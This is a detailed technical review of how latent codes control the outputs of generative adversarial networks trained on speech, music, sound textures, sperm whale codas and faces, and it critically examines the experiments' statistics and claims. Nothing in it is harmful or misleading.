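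| Third | carry 47% | carry 100% |
| Second | like 36%, water 32% | water 100% |
| Second and third | year 50%, water 32% | Unclear, closest to "like" |
| First | greasy 47% | greasy 93% |
| First and third | suit 46% | "suit" with a different vowel, 87% |
| First and second | ask 61% | ask 100% |
| All three | dark 54% | dark 100% |

With the active bits set to 2, six words had clear codes, with an average success rate of 50.8 per cent. With them set to 15, most codes produced one word nearly every time. The code with no active bits never clearly corresponded to one word, and the higher setting can't change it because all its bits are zero. Beguš therefore recommends training on one word fewer than the number of codes.

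An extreme value can change the word a code produces as well as make it more reliable, which casts doubt on Beguš's argument that extreme values reveal the word each code really stands for. In the table, the code with the second and third bits active produced "year" in half its outputs and "like" in none at 2, but at 15 it produced something closer to "like". With only the second bit active, "like" was slightly ahead at 2, but at 15 all the outputs were "water".

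The outputs at 15 are also almost identical, because such large values outweigh the 97 random variables. A hundred near-copies of "dark" show that the code overrides the other inputs, but they provide little more evidence of what the code means than a single output would.

### A code for each of 6,229 words

The largest test used every word in TIMIT, with 54,378 recordings of 6,229 different words. Thirteen bits gave the network 8,192 codes, about 2,000 more than the number of words. Beguš chose 70 of the codes, generated a set of outputs for each, and transcribed the outputs himself. This time he set the active bits to 1 or 1.1, because much larger values produced unintelligible sound.

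| Result | Codes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly one clear word | 29 | 41.4% |
| A consistent sequence of sounds, but no identifiable word | 27 | 38.6% |
| Unclear and variable | 14 | 20.0% |

The network had learned rare words such as "dirty", which has only 15 recordings, as well as common ones such as "that". Six words had more than one code among the 70. Changing a single bit could turn "is" into "let", or "greasy" into "see", but sometimes it had little effect.

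These results came from values close to the training range, so they are better evidence of what the codes do in normal use than the results at 15. But the 70 codes may not represent the other 8,122. In a few cases, the word Beguš credited was not the most frequent output but the one he could identify. Large values failed, which shows that setting codes beyond the training range is not a general way to make a speech network more reliable.

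### Does one bit stand for [s]?

In the eight-word network, the codes for "greasy", "suit", "ask" and "dark" are the four with the first bit active. The first three words contain [s]. "Dark" does not, but TIMIT speakers often read it just before "suit", and about 27 of the first 100 recordings have [s]-like noise at the end. Beguš suggests that the first bit may stand for [s], and calculates how often such an arrangement would arise by chance:

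1. Four words with [s]-like noise can occupy four of the eight codes in 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways.
2. Four codes share a bit if that bit is 0 in all of them or active in all of them. With three bits and two possible values, there are 3 × 2 = 6 such groups.
3. The chance is therefore 6/70, or 8.6 per cent.

This is weak evidence, and it depends on counting "dark". Without "dark", three words can occupy three of the eight codes in 56 ways. Each of the six groups contains four sets of three codes, so the chance that all three words fall in one group rises to 24/56, or 43 per cent.

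For the four codes whose first bit is 0, Beguš lists 43, 41, 1 and 0 outputs with an s, z or f. He then attributes a high count for the "year" code to recordings in which "year" sounds like "shear", but his list gives that code a count of 0. The appendix shows that the list is in the right order and the explanation refers to the wrong code. With only the third bit active, 23 outputs were "suit", and with no bits active, 32 were "ask" or "greasy", so neither of those codes can have a count of 0 or 1.

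Adding up the outputs of "ask", "greasy" and "suit" listed in the appendix also gives a minimum number of outputs with [s] for three of the four codes with the first bit active. For the fourth, the "dark" code, Beguš reports 35 outputs with [s].

| Second and third bits | Outputs with [s]-like noise, first bit at 0 | First bit at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0 | 43 | At least 66 |
| Third at 2 | 41 | At least 46 |
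| Second at 2 | 1 | At least 83 |
| Both at 2 | 0 | 35 |

Turning the first bit on raises the rate of [s] in every row, though by very different amounts, and raises the overall rate from 21 per cent to at least 57 per cent. When the first bit is off, turning the second on cuts the rate from 43 per cent to 1 per cent. Yet "ask", which needs both bits, has [s] in at least 83 per cent of outputs. Even if every output with only the first bit on contained [s], the interaction between the two bits would be at least 83 − 100 − 1 + 43 = 25 percentage points. Adding their separate effects would therefore underestimate how often the two bits together produce [s] by at least that much.

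### How the network came to produce "start"

Some outputs of the "dark" code sounded like "start" and others like "sart". No training word contains [s] followed directly by [t]. Beguš interprets these outputs as [s] added to "dark", and considers them one of the best examples of a network creatively recombining speech sounds.

The change from "dark" to "start" is smaller than it looks in spelling. English speakers usually begin a word like "dark" with little or no vibration of the vocal folds, and the [t] in "start" has almost no puff of air, so this [d] and [t] are very similar. Adding [s] to the front of "dark" therefore gives something close to "stark". The network still had to place [s] before a consonant at the beginning of a word, a sequence it had never encountered, and it also changed the final [k] to [t].

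The "start" outputs suggest that the network can combine parts of different words, but they are much weaker evidence that a user can make it do so by choosing the right bits. Beguš shows two outputs transcribed as "start" and two as "sart", but no setting that reliably produces either. With all three bits at 5, seven of 100 outputs sounded like "sark" and the other 93 like "dark". With all three at 15, all 100 sounded like "dark", though [s] should have become more common if the first bit simply added it.

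### Bits and sounds in later networks

Beguš and Zhou (2022), in *Modeling speech recognition and synthesis simultaneously*, repeated the eight-word experiment with both designs and a partly different set of words. A paid phonetician who was not an author labelled 1,600 outputs generated with the active code entries set to 3. The best results were for "greasy", which appeared in all 100 outputs for its one-hot code, and "water", which appeared in 96 for its one-hot code and 99 for its binary code.

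They also tested the Q-networks, which had never received real speech, on 1,067 unseen TIMIT recordings. For most words, the Q-network assigned one code far more often than the others, though there were exceptions, especially with binary codes. [s]-like noise was associated with a value of 0 in the third bit of the binary network and a value of 1 in the first bit of the 2021 network. The choice of bit and value is arbitrary, but finding such a link in a second network makes coincidence less likely.

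A larger network with a nine-bit code provides better evidence. It was trained on 508 words from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and its word codes were only moderately successful. For 20 randomly chosen words, Beguš and Zhou checked whether the code the Q-network assigned most often to a word was also assigned to that word more often than to any other word. This was true for four words, and five more were tied.

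Initial [s] was easier to find and depended on three bits together. Of the recordings that the Q-network classified with all three bits at 0, 47.9 per cent began with [s], compared with 5.0 per cent of those with all three at 1. Beguš and Zhou also tested the generator by raising the three bits gradually from 0 to 3 with everything else fixed. In 11 of 20 series, the output began with an [s] that disappeared as the values rose, and in about eight of those the first consonant was the only major change.

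The authors labelled these series themselves, but the result is still stronger than the 8.6 per cent calculation because it covers about 54 words that begin with [s] and comes from changing the bits. It also shows that the network needed a group of bits for one sound, and that changing the group had the intended effect from only about half of the starting points.

### Copying a syllable that training never copied

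Many languages change a word's meaning by repeating part of it, which linguists call reduplication. For *Identity-Based Patterns in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021), Beguš trained a ciwGAN on 996 recordings of invented words, all read by one speaker. Most words appeared both in a plain form, such as "pala", and in a form with the first syllable repeated, such as "papala". Words starting with [s] appeared only in the plain form.

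The code had two entries, and the network used them to separate plain words from repeated ones. Beguš judged all the outputs himself.

| Code | Outputs with a repeated syllable |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 22% |
| (0, 1) | 60% |
| (5, 0) | 2% |
| (0, 5) | 87% |

So at the values used in training, the code was far from reliable at switching words between plain and repeated forms. When Beguš moved it gradually from (1.5, 0) through (0, 0) to (0, 1.5), with the other inputs fixed, 55 of 100 series never changed form. In 25 of the other 45, the rest of the word stayed the same. That is much more often than expected by chance, but only a quarter of all starting points gave the clean change from "pala" to "papala".

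He then combined this control with z90, the random variable that a regression had linked most closely to [s]. With the code at (0, 7.25) and z90 at 7, about 33 of 100 outputs were words like "sasiru", with a repeated [s] syllable. The training data contained no such words. The remaining outputs had either a repeated syllable with a different consonant or a plain [s] word.

This tests composition, because simply attaching a familiar syllable would give "pasiru" or "tasiru". Beguš found no outputs in which the two consonants clearly differed, so the network had learned to copy the consonant. But two thirds of the outputs lacked one of the two requested features. Beguš doesn't give the success rate of each control alone at these values, so how the two controls interact is unknown.

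A plain WaveGAN trained on the same recordings produced the combination in only 1 of 100 outputs with one pair of variables and 4 of 100 with another. Beguš attributes the difference to the Q-network and the one-hot code. That is plausible, but he compared one network of each kind and used different latent values for each, so other differences between the runs could also have contributed.

### Negative codes and joined words

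Beguš, Lu and Wang (2023), in *Basic syntax from speech*, found that networks trained only on single words can produce two or three words in a row. They do this mostly when entries in the code are negative, although the codes used in training contained only 0s and 1s. In the five-word ciwGAN, the code (0, −2, −2, −2, 0) produced "suit year" in 8 of 10 outputs. Another network occasionally produced "box under water".

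To test the pattern more systematically, they trained two networks that generate two seconds of sound, and tried thousands of codes on each. Whisper, a speech recogniser that they had adapted with 400 hand-labelled outputs, counted the words. Lowering the sum of the five code entries by 10 multiplied the odds of getting more than one word by about 4 in the larger test, which had 168,070 outputs, and by about 2.5 in the smaller one, which had 31,250. Whisper distinguished one word from several with 88 per cent accuracy, which is good enough for such a large trend. It identified the exact words with only about 54 per cent accuracy, so the counts of particular word pairs are less certain.

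Beguš and colleagues also found joining in networks whose training words always came at the start of the clip, so it doesn't depend on training on words in different positions. They also found it in a network trained on one recording at a time, so it can't come only from averaging several words within a batch.

For composition, the most relevant experiment combined a positive code entry with a negative one in a ten-word network. Setting the third entry to −1.5 produced a rather unclear "greasy" in about half the outputs. Setting the seventh to −8 produced "carry" after another word that was hard to identify. Beguš and colleagues then added positive entries for other words:

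| Positive entry | Negative entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| year, at 4 | Third, at −6.5 | "year greasy" |
| suit, at 3 | Third, at −5 | "suit greasy" |
| ask, at 3 | Third, at −8 | "ask greasy" |
| water, at 1 | Third, at −8 | "water greasy" |
| suit, at 7 | Seventh, at −12 | "suit carry" |
| ask, at 5 | Seventh, at −24 | "ask carry" |

The "greasy" pairs appeared in 9 or 10 of 10 outputs, and the word with the positive entry always came first. This is the clearest case of the controls for two words working together, and it comes from a one-hot network, a type that *Latent Spacecraft* calls non-compositional.

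The controls don't simply add, though. The researchers used a different strength for nearly every pair, whereas if the controls added, a setting of −5 for "greasy" should work with every other word. They found settings that worked for four of the ten possible pairs with "greasy" and two of the ten with "carry". A user could not have predicted the right settings, or which pairs would work, from the effects of the single entries.

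Reversing an entry's sign also has no consistent effect on the word here. The positive entries are assigned the same words as in the earlier ten-word test, so this seems to be the same network at another stage of training. In that test, a positive third entry stood for "oily", and here a negative one gives "greasy". A positive seventh entry stood for "carry", and here a negative one also gives "carry".

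Beguš and colleagues attribute the joining of words to a process they call disinhibition, named after brain cells that become active when something suppresses the cells that normally suppress them. Negative code values activate first-layer units that positive values keep inactive. The weights and ReLU predict this reversal, and plots of the layer show it. But this doesn't explain why those units produce a recognisable second word. Words also sometimes join when all the code values are positive, so disinhibition can't be the whole explanation.

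Another network was trained on "greasy", "suit" and "water", alone and in pairs, but never on "greasy" and "suit" together. When its code was set to (15, 0, 0), it produced "greasy suit" in 17 of 20 outputs. Because a single large entry triggered the whole phrase, the result shows that the network can produce a new pair of words, but not that the effects of two entries can be combined.

### Nasal sounds in English and French

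In *Exploring How Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Phonological Representations*, Chen and Elsner (2023) tested whether single latent variables control single sound features, using nasality as their example. Nasal sounds, such as [n], are made with air flowing through the nose. English vowels become nasal only before a nasal consonant, as in "ban", while French vowels can be nasal by themselves, which can distinguish one word from another. Chen and Elsner trained one ciwGAN on 8,729 English syllables and another on 4,686 French ones, and used a neural network to detect nasal sounds in the outputs.

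In the English network, regression linked seven variables to nasal consonants, but only two clearly controlled them, and one of these outweighed the other when both were changed. No variable controlled vowel nasality separately. In the French network, two variables controlled nasal consonants and two others controlled nasal vowels. This fits the difference between the languages, and Chen and Elsner take the result as evidence that GANs can learn which sound features are independent.

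The two French vowel variables, z88 and z91, interacted. Nasal vowels tended to appear when z88 was positive and z91 was negative, but not when only one condition was met. If nasal vowels score 1 and others 0, the four cases score 0, 0, 0 and 1, which gives an interaction of 1. When Chen and Elsner trained a network on equal numbers of English syllables with and without nasal consonants, nasal consonants tended to appear unless z60 and z68 were both negative. Starting from two negative values, the scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the interaction is −1.

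The detector's yes-or-no labels may have created part of these interactions, so researchers would need to measure how nasal the sound is to find out whether the effects on the sound itself are additive.

As Chen and Elsner conclude, their results qualify Beguš's claim that single variables correspond to identifiable sound features, though his first study had already linked [s] to at least seven variables. The results are less relevant to the word codes, because Chen and Elsner trained on syllables and changed the random variables, not the code. A code can reliably produce "water" even if its individual sounds don't each have a single controlling variable.

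### What the word codes have in common inside the network

A one-hot network could store each word as an unrelated pattern, or it could use similar patterns for the same sound in different words. In *Exploring the Encoding of Linguistic Representations in the Fully-Connected Layer*, Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš (2025) looked for shared patterns in the generator's first layer. In this layer, each latent variable has its own grid of weights, with one column for each of 16 positions in time. Their ciwGAN has no ReLU directly after the first layer, so the contributions of two code entries add exactly there, and any interaction between them has to come from later layers.

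The researchers fed each code entry's grid directly into the later layers, without random variables or offsets. Each of the nine grids produced its own word. The grids of the random variables did not produce recognisable words, and their weights were smaller on average.

Ferenc Šegedin and Beguš then looked for single columns that produced only a vowel, and found 12 across the nine words. Columns for similar vowels had similar weights, even when they came from different words. The column for the "ee" sound in "greasy" resembled the one from "beer" and differed from the one from "wash". One exception was the last vowel of "carry", which also sounded unusual. The evidence is somewhat harder to interpret because "beer" and "wash" are missing from the published list of nine training words. Still, training did not directly reward the network for sharing patterns between words, and sharing could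 even have made the words harder for the Q-network to distinguish.

Combining these columns can produce a sound that none of them produces alone. When the researchers placed three vowel columns side by side, using the second vowel of "greasy" and the vowel of "suit" in all eight possible arrangements, every output began with [s], although each column alone produced only a vowel. When they divided the channels into groups of 64, some groups produced mostly [s]-like noise and others mostly a vowel. Both vowels follow [s] in their original words, so the columns may carry traces of the neighbouring sound. Repeating the test with vowels from words without [s] would show whether the effect is more general.

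In *A Technique for Isolating Lexically-Independent Phonetic Dependencies in Generative CNNs*, Ferenc Šegedin (2025) tested what a network's later layers had learned about sound sequences by replacing the first layer's output with random numbers. He trained some networks on six synthetic words in which [s] never comes directly before a vowel, such as "scope" and "past", and others on a set that included "sap" and "bossy", where it does. With the random numbers, a standard network with 1,024 channels produced almost no recognisable speech, while a network with only eight channels produced varied sequences of speech-like sounds.

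Ferenc Šegedin found that the gap between the end of [s] and the start of the next vowel was about 0.02 seconds longer in networks trained on words without [s] before a vowel. Bypassing the first layer did not change this effect by a statistically significant amount, so the later layers seem to have learned at least part of the restriction independently of any word code. They may not have learned all of it, since his best estimate is that the bypass reduced the effect by about a third, and the margin of error allows for a reduction of almost 90 per cent.

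In the generator, the first study finds similar vowels in the weights of different word codes, and the second finds a restriction on neighbouring sounds in the layers that all words use. Neither pattern requires a latent variable for each sound, so a network can reuse sounds across its words even though changing the word code doesn't let a user control them separately.

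## Latent controls for music, sound textures and sperm whale calls

Chen and Elsner could test for nasality because phoneticians already had a concept of it and a way to detect it. Musicians have exact names for pitches but only loose words, such as "warm" or "hard", for most other qualities of a sound. Nobody knows which properties of a sperm whale's call matter to other whales. Some researchers who work with these sounds give the network labels or measurements during training, while others search a trained network for controls and then measure their effects.

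### A supplied pitch and a latent timbre

*GANSynth* (Engel, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) uses 70,379 four-second notes from acoustic instruments. Its generator takes 256 Gaussian random numbers and a one-hot code for 61 pitches, from about 32 to 1,000 hertz. The discriminator also predicts each note's pitch, and training rewards the generator when this prediction matches the code. This resembles InfoGAN's Q-network, except that every training note has a pitch label, so each entry in the code has a fixed meaning from the start. The 256 numbers must account for all other variation, chiefly timbre, the quality that distinguishes a trumpet from a flute on the same note.

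GANSynth produces a waveform indirectly, by first generating the strength of each frequency over time and the rate at which that frequency's phase advances. This rate is constant for a steady tone. Engel and colleagues compared GANSynth with a WaveGAN and with WaveNet, a slower network that produces one sample at a time, after giving both the same pitch code. A classifier trained on real notes checked the pitch, and listeners judged which of two notes at the same pitch had better audio quality.

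| Source of the notes | Correct pitch | Comparisons won, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 98.2% | 549 |
| Best GANSynth | 97.9% | 485 |
| WaveNet | 92.7% | 359 |
| WaveGAN | 82.7% | 216 |

The pitch control works almost perfectly, but the evidence that timbre stays the same when the pitch changes is weaker. Engel and colleagues held the 256 numbers of the latent code fixed, varied the pitch over five octaves, and judged that the timbre remained largely intact. They also changed both controls at once by playing a Bach prelude while moving through 15 random latent codes. The timbre changed smoothly and the notes stayed correct. They give sound examples and pictures but no measurement of timbre.

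The training objective doesn't reward constant timbre. Take a generator G with latent code z and pitch k, and build a second one that rotates z differently for each pitch:

G′(z, k) = G(Rₖz, k)

Like the earlier rotation that mixed smiling with age, this one makes no difference to training. But in the second generator, the same z could sound like a trumpet on one note and a marimba on the next. GANSynth's architecture probably makes this less likely, because its first layer adds a fixed contribution for each pitch to the contribution from z, and all pitches share the later layers.

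Even a perfectly trained generator would have to change timbre with pitch for some codes. An ordinary flute can't play much below 262 hertz, so the training notes at 100 hertz include no flutes. Since z is independent of pitch, a code that gives a flute at 500 hertz must give something else at 100, or the discriminator could detect the note as fake. Missing combinations in the training data also prevented straight axes for masculinity and hair length in StyleGAN's z.

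### Drum sounds with measured features

The labels given to a generator can be measurements instead of names. In *DrumGAN*, Nistal, Lattner and Richard (2020) used a public program to measure perceptual features of kick drums, snares and cymbals, and gave these measurements to the generator along with 128 Gaussian random numbers. *DrumGAN VST* (2022), which describes a plug-in based on the network, lists boominess, hardness and roughness among the seven features. The discriminator estimates the features from the sound, and a squared-error penalty trains the generator to match them. Nistal and colleagues report that the features shape the drums' perceptual character.

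These controls have a known meaning, and the same program can test them by measuring the output. But they aren't independent. A drum's boominess and hardness both depend on its sound, and if nearly all the boomy drums in the collection are soft, the generator has hardly ever had to make a boomy, hard one. Whether it can make one on request depends on whether it can combine the two features. Passing the test would also show only that the output satisfies the measuring program, whose measurements may not match listeners' judgments of unusual sounds.

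### Finding controls by principal components or by example

GANSynth's 256 latent numbers are unlabeled. According to Tahiroğlu, Kastemaa and Koli (2021), musicians using such a model mostly have to sample random codes and move between them. *GANSpaceSynth* applies GANSpace, the method based on principal components, to a trained GANSynth so that musicians can identify audio features and choose whether they are present. Pitch was already a control in GANSynth, but someone has to listen to these other features before naming them.

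GANSynth has no w vector, but GANSpace's procedure for BigGAN doesn't need one because it analyses activations inside the generator. Each pitch adds its own contribution to GANSynth's first layer, so if the sampled notes cover many pitches, some of the leading principal components may partly describe pitch. Sampling at a single pitch avoids this, but the components found in later layers may not work for other pitches.

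Some musicians don't want perfectly predictable controls. *AI-terity 2.0* describes a soft, deformable instrument that uses GANSpaceSynth. Its designers wanted to give the player more accurate control while keeping them in an "active and uncertain state of exploration". Horta Valenzuela and Tomás (2025) found that artists often rely on chance when they explore audio models. They applied principal component analysis to RAVE, an audio autoencoder, and restricted the search to selected regions of its latent space.

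Sound textures, such as rain or footsteps, have neither a melody nor words to label. *Signal Representations for Synthesizing Audio Textures with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) gives the rate of dripping water as an example of something a user might want to control. A user who can't describe the desired change precisely can still supply sounds that have it. Kamath and colleagues use example sounds in this way to define directions in a StyleGAN-type generator of textures. The basic calculation is short:

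1. Collect a few sounds with fast dripping and a few with slow dripping.
2. For each one, find a w from which the generator produces a similar sound.
3. Average the w vectors in each group and subtract:

direction = average w for fast − average w for slow

The examples replace a classifier and thousands of labels, but the direction also picks up any other difference between the two groups. If the fast drips are also louder, the direction will probably raise both rate and loudness. Synthetic examples reduce this risk because a simple program can change only the rate. However, they may sound unlike the generator's training data, in which case step 2 finds only a rough match.

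Dripping has the advantage that a computer can count the drips. Counting drips per second at several steps along the direction would test whether the rate rises steadily, and measuring loudness at each step would show any side effect on loudness.

### A five-bit code for sperm whale calls

Nobody can supply examples of a feature in sperm whale calls because nobody knows which features to look for. Sperm whales exchange codas, which are series of clicks that last less than two seconds. Biologists classify codas mainly by the number of clicks and their timing. The type "1+1+3", for example, has five clicks, with longer gaps after the first and second.

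Beguš, Leban and Gero (2023), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, trained a fiwGAN, the network with a binary code for words, on 2,209 sperm whale codas recorded off Dominica. They used only the five most common coda types, all with four or five clicks. The generator received five code bits and 95 random variables. The journal version (Beguš, Leban and Gero, 2026), published in *Royal Society Open Science* in August 2026, presents the same method and main findings.

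They treated the finished generator as an experiment, with the value of a bit as the dose of a drug:

1. Draw 2,500 sets of the 95 random variables.
2. Raise one bit in steps from −1 to 12.5, with the other four at zero, and generate a sound from every set at every step.
3. Measure a property Y of each sound, such as the number of clicks.
4. Calculate the average effect of a value t compared with a baseline t₀:

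effect(t) = average Y at t − average Y at t₀

Every set of random variables receives every dose, which is impossible in most medical trials, so differences between the sets can't bias the comparison. The experiment establishes that the bit changes this generator's output. Beguš, Leban and Gero note that this is causation within the model, not in whales.

The researchers chose extreme values because the bits had overlapping effects between −1 and 1. They call that interval the training range, although the bits were only ever 0 or 1 in training. Values below −1 produced noise too often for them to measure the bits' effects, and noise also increased at high values. They stopped at 12.5, where their measurements were still consistent.

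### Which bit changed what

The preprint also gives the average slope of each effect, which is how much the property changes for each unit added to the bit. The table shows the slopes for values above 1. The frequencies are presumably in hertz.

| Bit | Number of clicks | Average frequency of the clicks | Variation in frequency between clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.082 | 128.6 | −10.4 |
| 1 | 0.079 | 11.0 | −10.4 |
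| 2 | −0.087 | 4.6 | −30.7 |
| 3 | −0.038 | −8.7 | 21.1 |
| 4 | −0.083 | −15.2 | −21.8 |

Beguš, Leban and Gero conclude that bit 1 encodes the number of clicks, bit 0 their average frequency, and bit 3 how much the frequency varies within a coda. They did not match bits 2 and 4 to any property.

The evidence for bit 0 looks strong, since its slope is more than eight times as large as any other in its column. The evidence for bit 1 is less clear, because bits 0, 2 and 4 each reduce the number of clicks slightly faster than bit 1 increases it. The argument for bit 1 is that its curve has a different shape. The effects of the other bits level off at high values, which suggests they are a general result of extreme settings.

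The slopes are also less independent of the average effects than they seem. If the steps are equal, all the intermediate values cancel, and the average slope over the full range is

(average Y at 12.5 − average Y at −1) / 13.5

This is the average effect between the two ends, divided by the distance. The two methods could hardly disagree.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of bit 0's effect at lower values. The average slope over the full range is 62, so the frequency rises by about 840 hertz in total. It rises by more than 1,400 hertz when the bit is above 1, so it must fall by around 600 hertz between −1 and 1. The other four bits show similar falls there, perhaps because outputs at −1 are often noise. According to the preprint, bit 0 separates from the others only at about 5. These figures don't show what the bit does at 0 and 1, its values in training.

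As bit 1 rises, the clicks move closer together and their spacing becomes more regular. Both trends hold for every number of clicks from 2 to 11. Real codas with more clicks also tend to be more regular and more closely spaced. The network had never received a coda with more than five clicks, yet some of its outputs resembled a real nine-click type. Beguš, Leban and Gero take this as a sign that it had learned a rule about how codas are built.

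Two features of the measurement make the spacing result less certain. First, when noise allowed several readings of a sound, the preprint's click detector selected the most evenly spaced one, which could make noisy codas look regular. The journal version reports that the conclusions don't depend on the detector's exact settings. Second, the codas are sorted by number of clicks, which bit 1 changes. The five-click codas at a low setting and those at a high setting therefore come from different sets of random variables, so the comparison within each group is no longer the clean experiment described above.

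Further checks support the link between a single bit and the number of clicks. Repeating the test with new random variables gave almost identical curves, and the same bit affected the number of clicks at an earlier stage of training. In a separate network with six bits, bit 0 controlled the number, and bit 4 had some influence. In a different kind of model, trained to predict the number of clicks from all 100 inputs, the random variables mattered much less than bit 1.

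The main experiment never raised two bits together. According to the preprint, the bits may interact with the random variables, since training doesn't force their effects to stay separate. The bits may also interact with each other for the same reason. The data needed for the interaction formula would be easy to generate by raising both bits 0 and 1 for the same 2,500 sets. This would show whether a higher frequency and extra clicks combine predictably.

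### From generated clicks to real recordings

Biologists had long classified codas by the number and timing of their clicks, so finding these properties in the network was mainly a check on the method. The two frequency properties were new candidates, and Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, looked for them in 1,375 real codas from whales wearing recording tags. They removed the silences between clicks and examined the formants, which are frequencies strengthened by resonance. Formants also distinguish human vowels.

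The codas fell into two groups. One had a single formant below 10,000 hertz, at about 5,780, and the other had two, at about 3,757 and 6,579. Researchers named these a-codas and i-codas after the human vowels. All ten whales with enough data produced both types, and a whale could switch between them within one exchange while repeating the same 1+1+3 rhythm. In some codas, the formants also rose or fell from click to click, like a diphthong. The two groups correspond to the property associated with bit 0, and the rising and falling patterns correspond to the one associated with bit 3.

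In 78 per cent of the codas, all the clicks were of the same type. If each click were independently a-type with a probability of 65 per cent, roughly the share of a-codas, only about 12 per cent of five-click codas would have clicks all of one type. The type therefore doesn't vary randomly from click to click, but a slowly changing cause, such as depth, could still explain the pattern because a coda lasts less than two seconds.

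Depth did correlate with the frequency of the spectral peak (0.59), which would account for about a third of the variation in that frequency. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues reply that both types occur at various depths, and that one diving whale produced a falling coda and then a rising one. They suggest that whales shape the sound with an air sac in the head. In a simple tube model, lengthening the sac from 2.2 to 2.7 centimetres would lower its resonance from about 7,800 to 6,400 hertz.

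This is better evidence about whales than any change in generated sound, because real recordings never pass through the generator, so the generator can't have created the two groups. An effect on generated sound at a setting of 12.5 may come from the structure of real codas or from the generator's behaviour at extreme values.

It is harder to say how much the network contributed to the discovery. It pointed to average frequency and variation within a coda, but it did not predict two distinct groups or the frequencies of their formants. Few people had looked for such patterns across whole codas, and a researcher who examined the spectra without a GAN might have found them too. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues describe the network's result as a clue.

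The follow-up examined recordings rather than the network, but it was not independent of the original data, because both studies used tag recordings made by the same project off Dominica between 2014 and 2018. If the tags or the water had distorted the sound, the GAN could have learned the distortion, and the researchers could then have found the same distortion in the recordings.

### What the critics dispute

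The marine biologist Luke Rendell suspects such a distortion and calls the comparison with vowels "completely nonsense". He explains in Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new* that each click contains several pulses in a row, which can create ripples in a recording that resemble the reported pattern.

The later pulses of a click are unlikely to cause the two i-coda formants. Two copies of a pulse separated by a delay τ produce ripples in the spectrum 1/τ apart. The first two pulses of a click were 3.1 milliseconds apart on average, which gives ripples about 320 hertz apart, while the formants are about 2,800 hertz apart. In the test that compared clicks within a coda, the researchers also cut each sound off 1.5 milliseconds after its peak, before the next pulse would usually arrive. A reflection with a delay of about 0.35 milliseconds could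 still produce the two formants.

*How articulate are the whales*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, argues for a reflection of this kind inside the whale's head. Its author expected the two types to vanish under different analysis settings, but in more than half of the settings tried, at least 90 per cent of the peak counts stayed the same. The author therefore accepts that the pattern is real but denies that whales control it, because a click lasts only a few milliseconds and no known muscle could shape it that fast. Commenters objected that a whale could adjust its anatomy between clicks or codas, which would give it much more time. Interference and control are compatible, since a whale might be able to change the path of the reflection.

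Beguš told Science News that his team had found the same pattern in recordings other laboratories had made with different equipment, but had not yet published that work. Such recordings would go a long way toward addressing the worry about tags, but they would not rule out the view of Stephanie King, another marine biologist, that the pattern may reflect how aroused the animal is. Shane Gero, a member of the team, agrees that it might encode an emotional state.

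In *The Phonology Of Sperm Whale Coda Vowels* (April 2026), Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues reported that a-codas are generally longer than i-codas, that i-codas come in short and long versions, and that the two types interact with the traditional classes based on clicks and timing. These findings complicate an argument in the GAN study, which cites the independence of frequency patterns and coda types as support for the separation of its bits. If frequency and timing are linked in real codas, an accurate generator has to reproduce the link, much as a speech network has to shorten the puff of air after [s].

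These results don't establish what the sounds mean. Training rewards the generator for any property that lets the Q-network recover the code, whether or not a whale would notice it. That property could reflect the whale's mood, its body size or the recording conditions just as well as a word. The researchers say that the coda vowels have no established function, and Rendell sees no evidence that whales respond to them.

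To find out, researchers would have to play whales codas that differ only in their formants and observe whether the whales react differently. *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* calls for interactive playback experiments in the wild, but warns that they could have long-term effects on a very vulnerable population. It therefore recommends first understanding the structure of the calls well enough to design clean test sounds. A generator could help make those sounds only if it could change the formants without changing the number or timing of the clicks.

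## Adding directions together in image generators

The best-known example of combining two latent changes comes from DCGAN. Radford and colleagues took the codes of men with glasses, subtracted the codes of men without glasses and added the codes of women without glasses, which produced a code for a woman with glasses. This tests composition because it uses three of the four cases in the interaction formula to predict the fourth, but the only evidence is a set of pictures.

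### "Man with glasses" minus "man" plus "woman"

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose three generated faces for each description: man with glasses, man without glasses, woman without glasses.
2. Average the three codes in each group.
3. Calculate Y = average for men with glasses − average for men without + average for women without.
4. Generate an image from Y.
5. Generate eight more images, each after adding a random number between −0.25 and 0.25 to every entry of Y.

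The results were unstable when each term used one code instead of an average of three. Part of the reason is presumably that subtracting the code for one man without glasses from the code for one man with them also captures accidental differences in pose, hair and lighting. Averaging shrinks these differences.

The size of Y's entries may also matter. As a rough calculation, if the codes are independent draws from the training range of −1 to 1, each entry has a variance of 1/3. With one code per term, the three variances add up to 1, and about a third of Y's entries fall outside that range. With three codes averaged per term, each average has a variance of 1/9, so Y's entries have a variance of 1/3, the same as an ordinary code's, and only about 8 per cent fall outside the range.

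*Generate Identity-Preserving Faces by Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes the same remedy. To close a woman's open mouth, its method adds the average code of several closed-mouth faces to hers and subtracts the average code of several open-mouth faces. It uses averages to keep the result stable.

The pictures from DCGAN show that arithmetic on codes can work where arithmetic on pixels fails. Adding and subtracting the images themselves gave only a noisy overlap of misaligned faces. But Radford and colleagues chose the starting faces and give no success rate. The nine pictures of each result also aren't nine separate successes, because they all come from codes close to the same Y.

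In a second demonstration, Radford and colleagues averaged the codes of four faces looking left and of four looking right, and used the difference between the two averages as a "turn" direction. They report that adding this direction to the codes of random faces reliably changed their pose, but again they give no success rate.

In *GANspection*, Ayyubi (2019) repeated the glasses arithmetic with DCGAN's published weights. The output had "some semblance" of a woman with glasses, but the image was too poor to be sure. Ordinary faces from the same weights had so many flaws that Ayyubi suspected earlier researchers of publishing only their best samples. The results were much clearer with ProGAN, where a smiling woman minus a neutral woman plus a neutral man gave a smiling man. DCGAN's weak result may therefore reflect its image quality more than its latent space, but these are also single examples.

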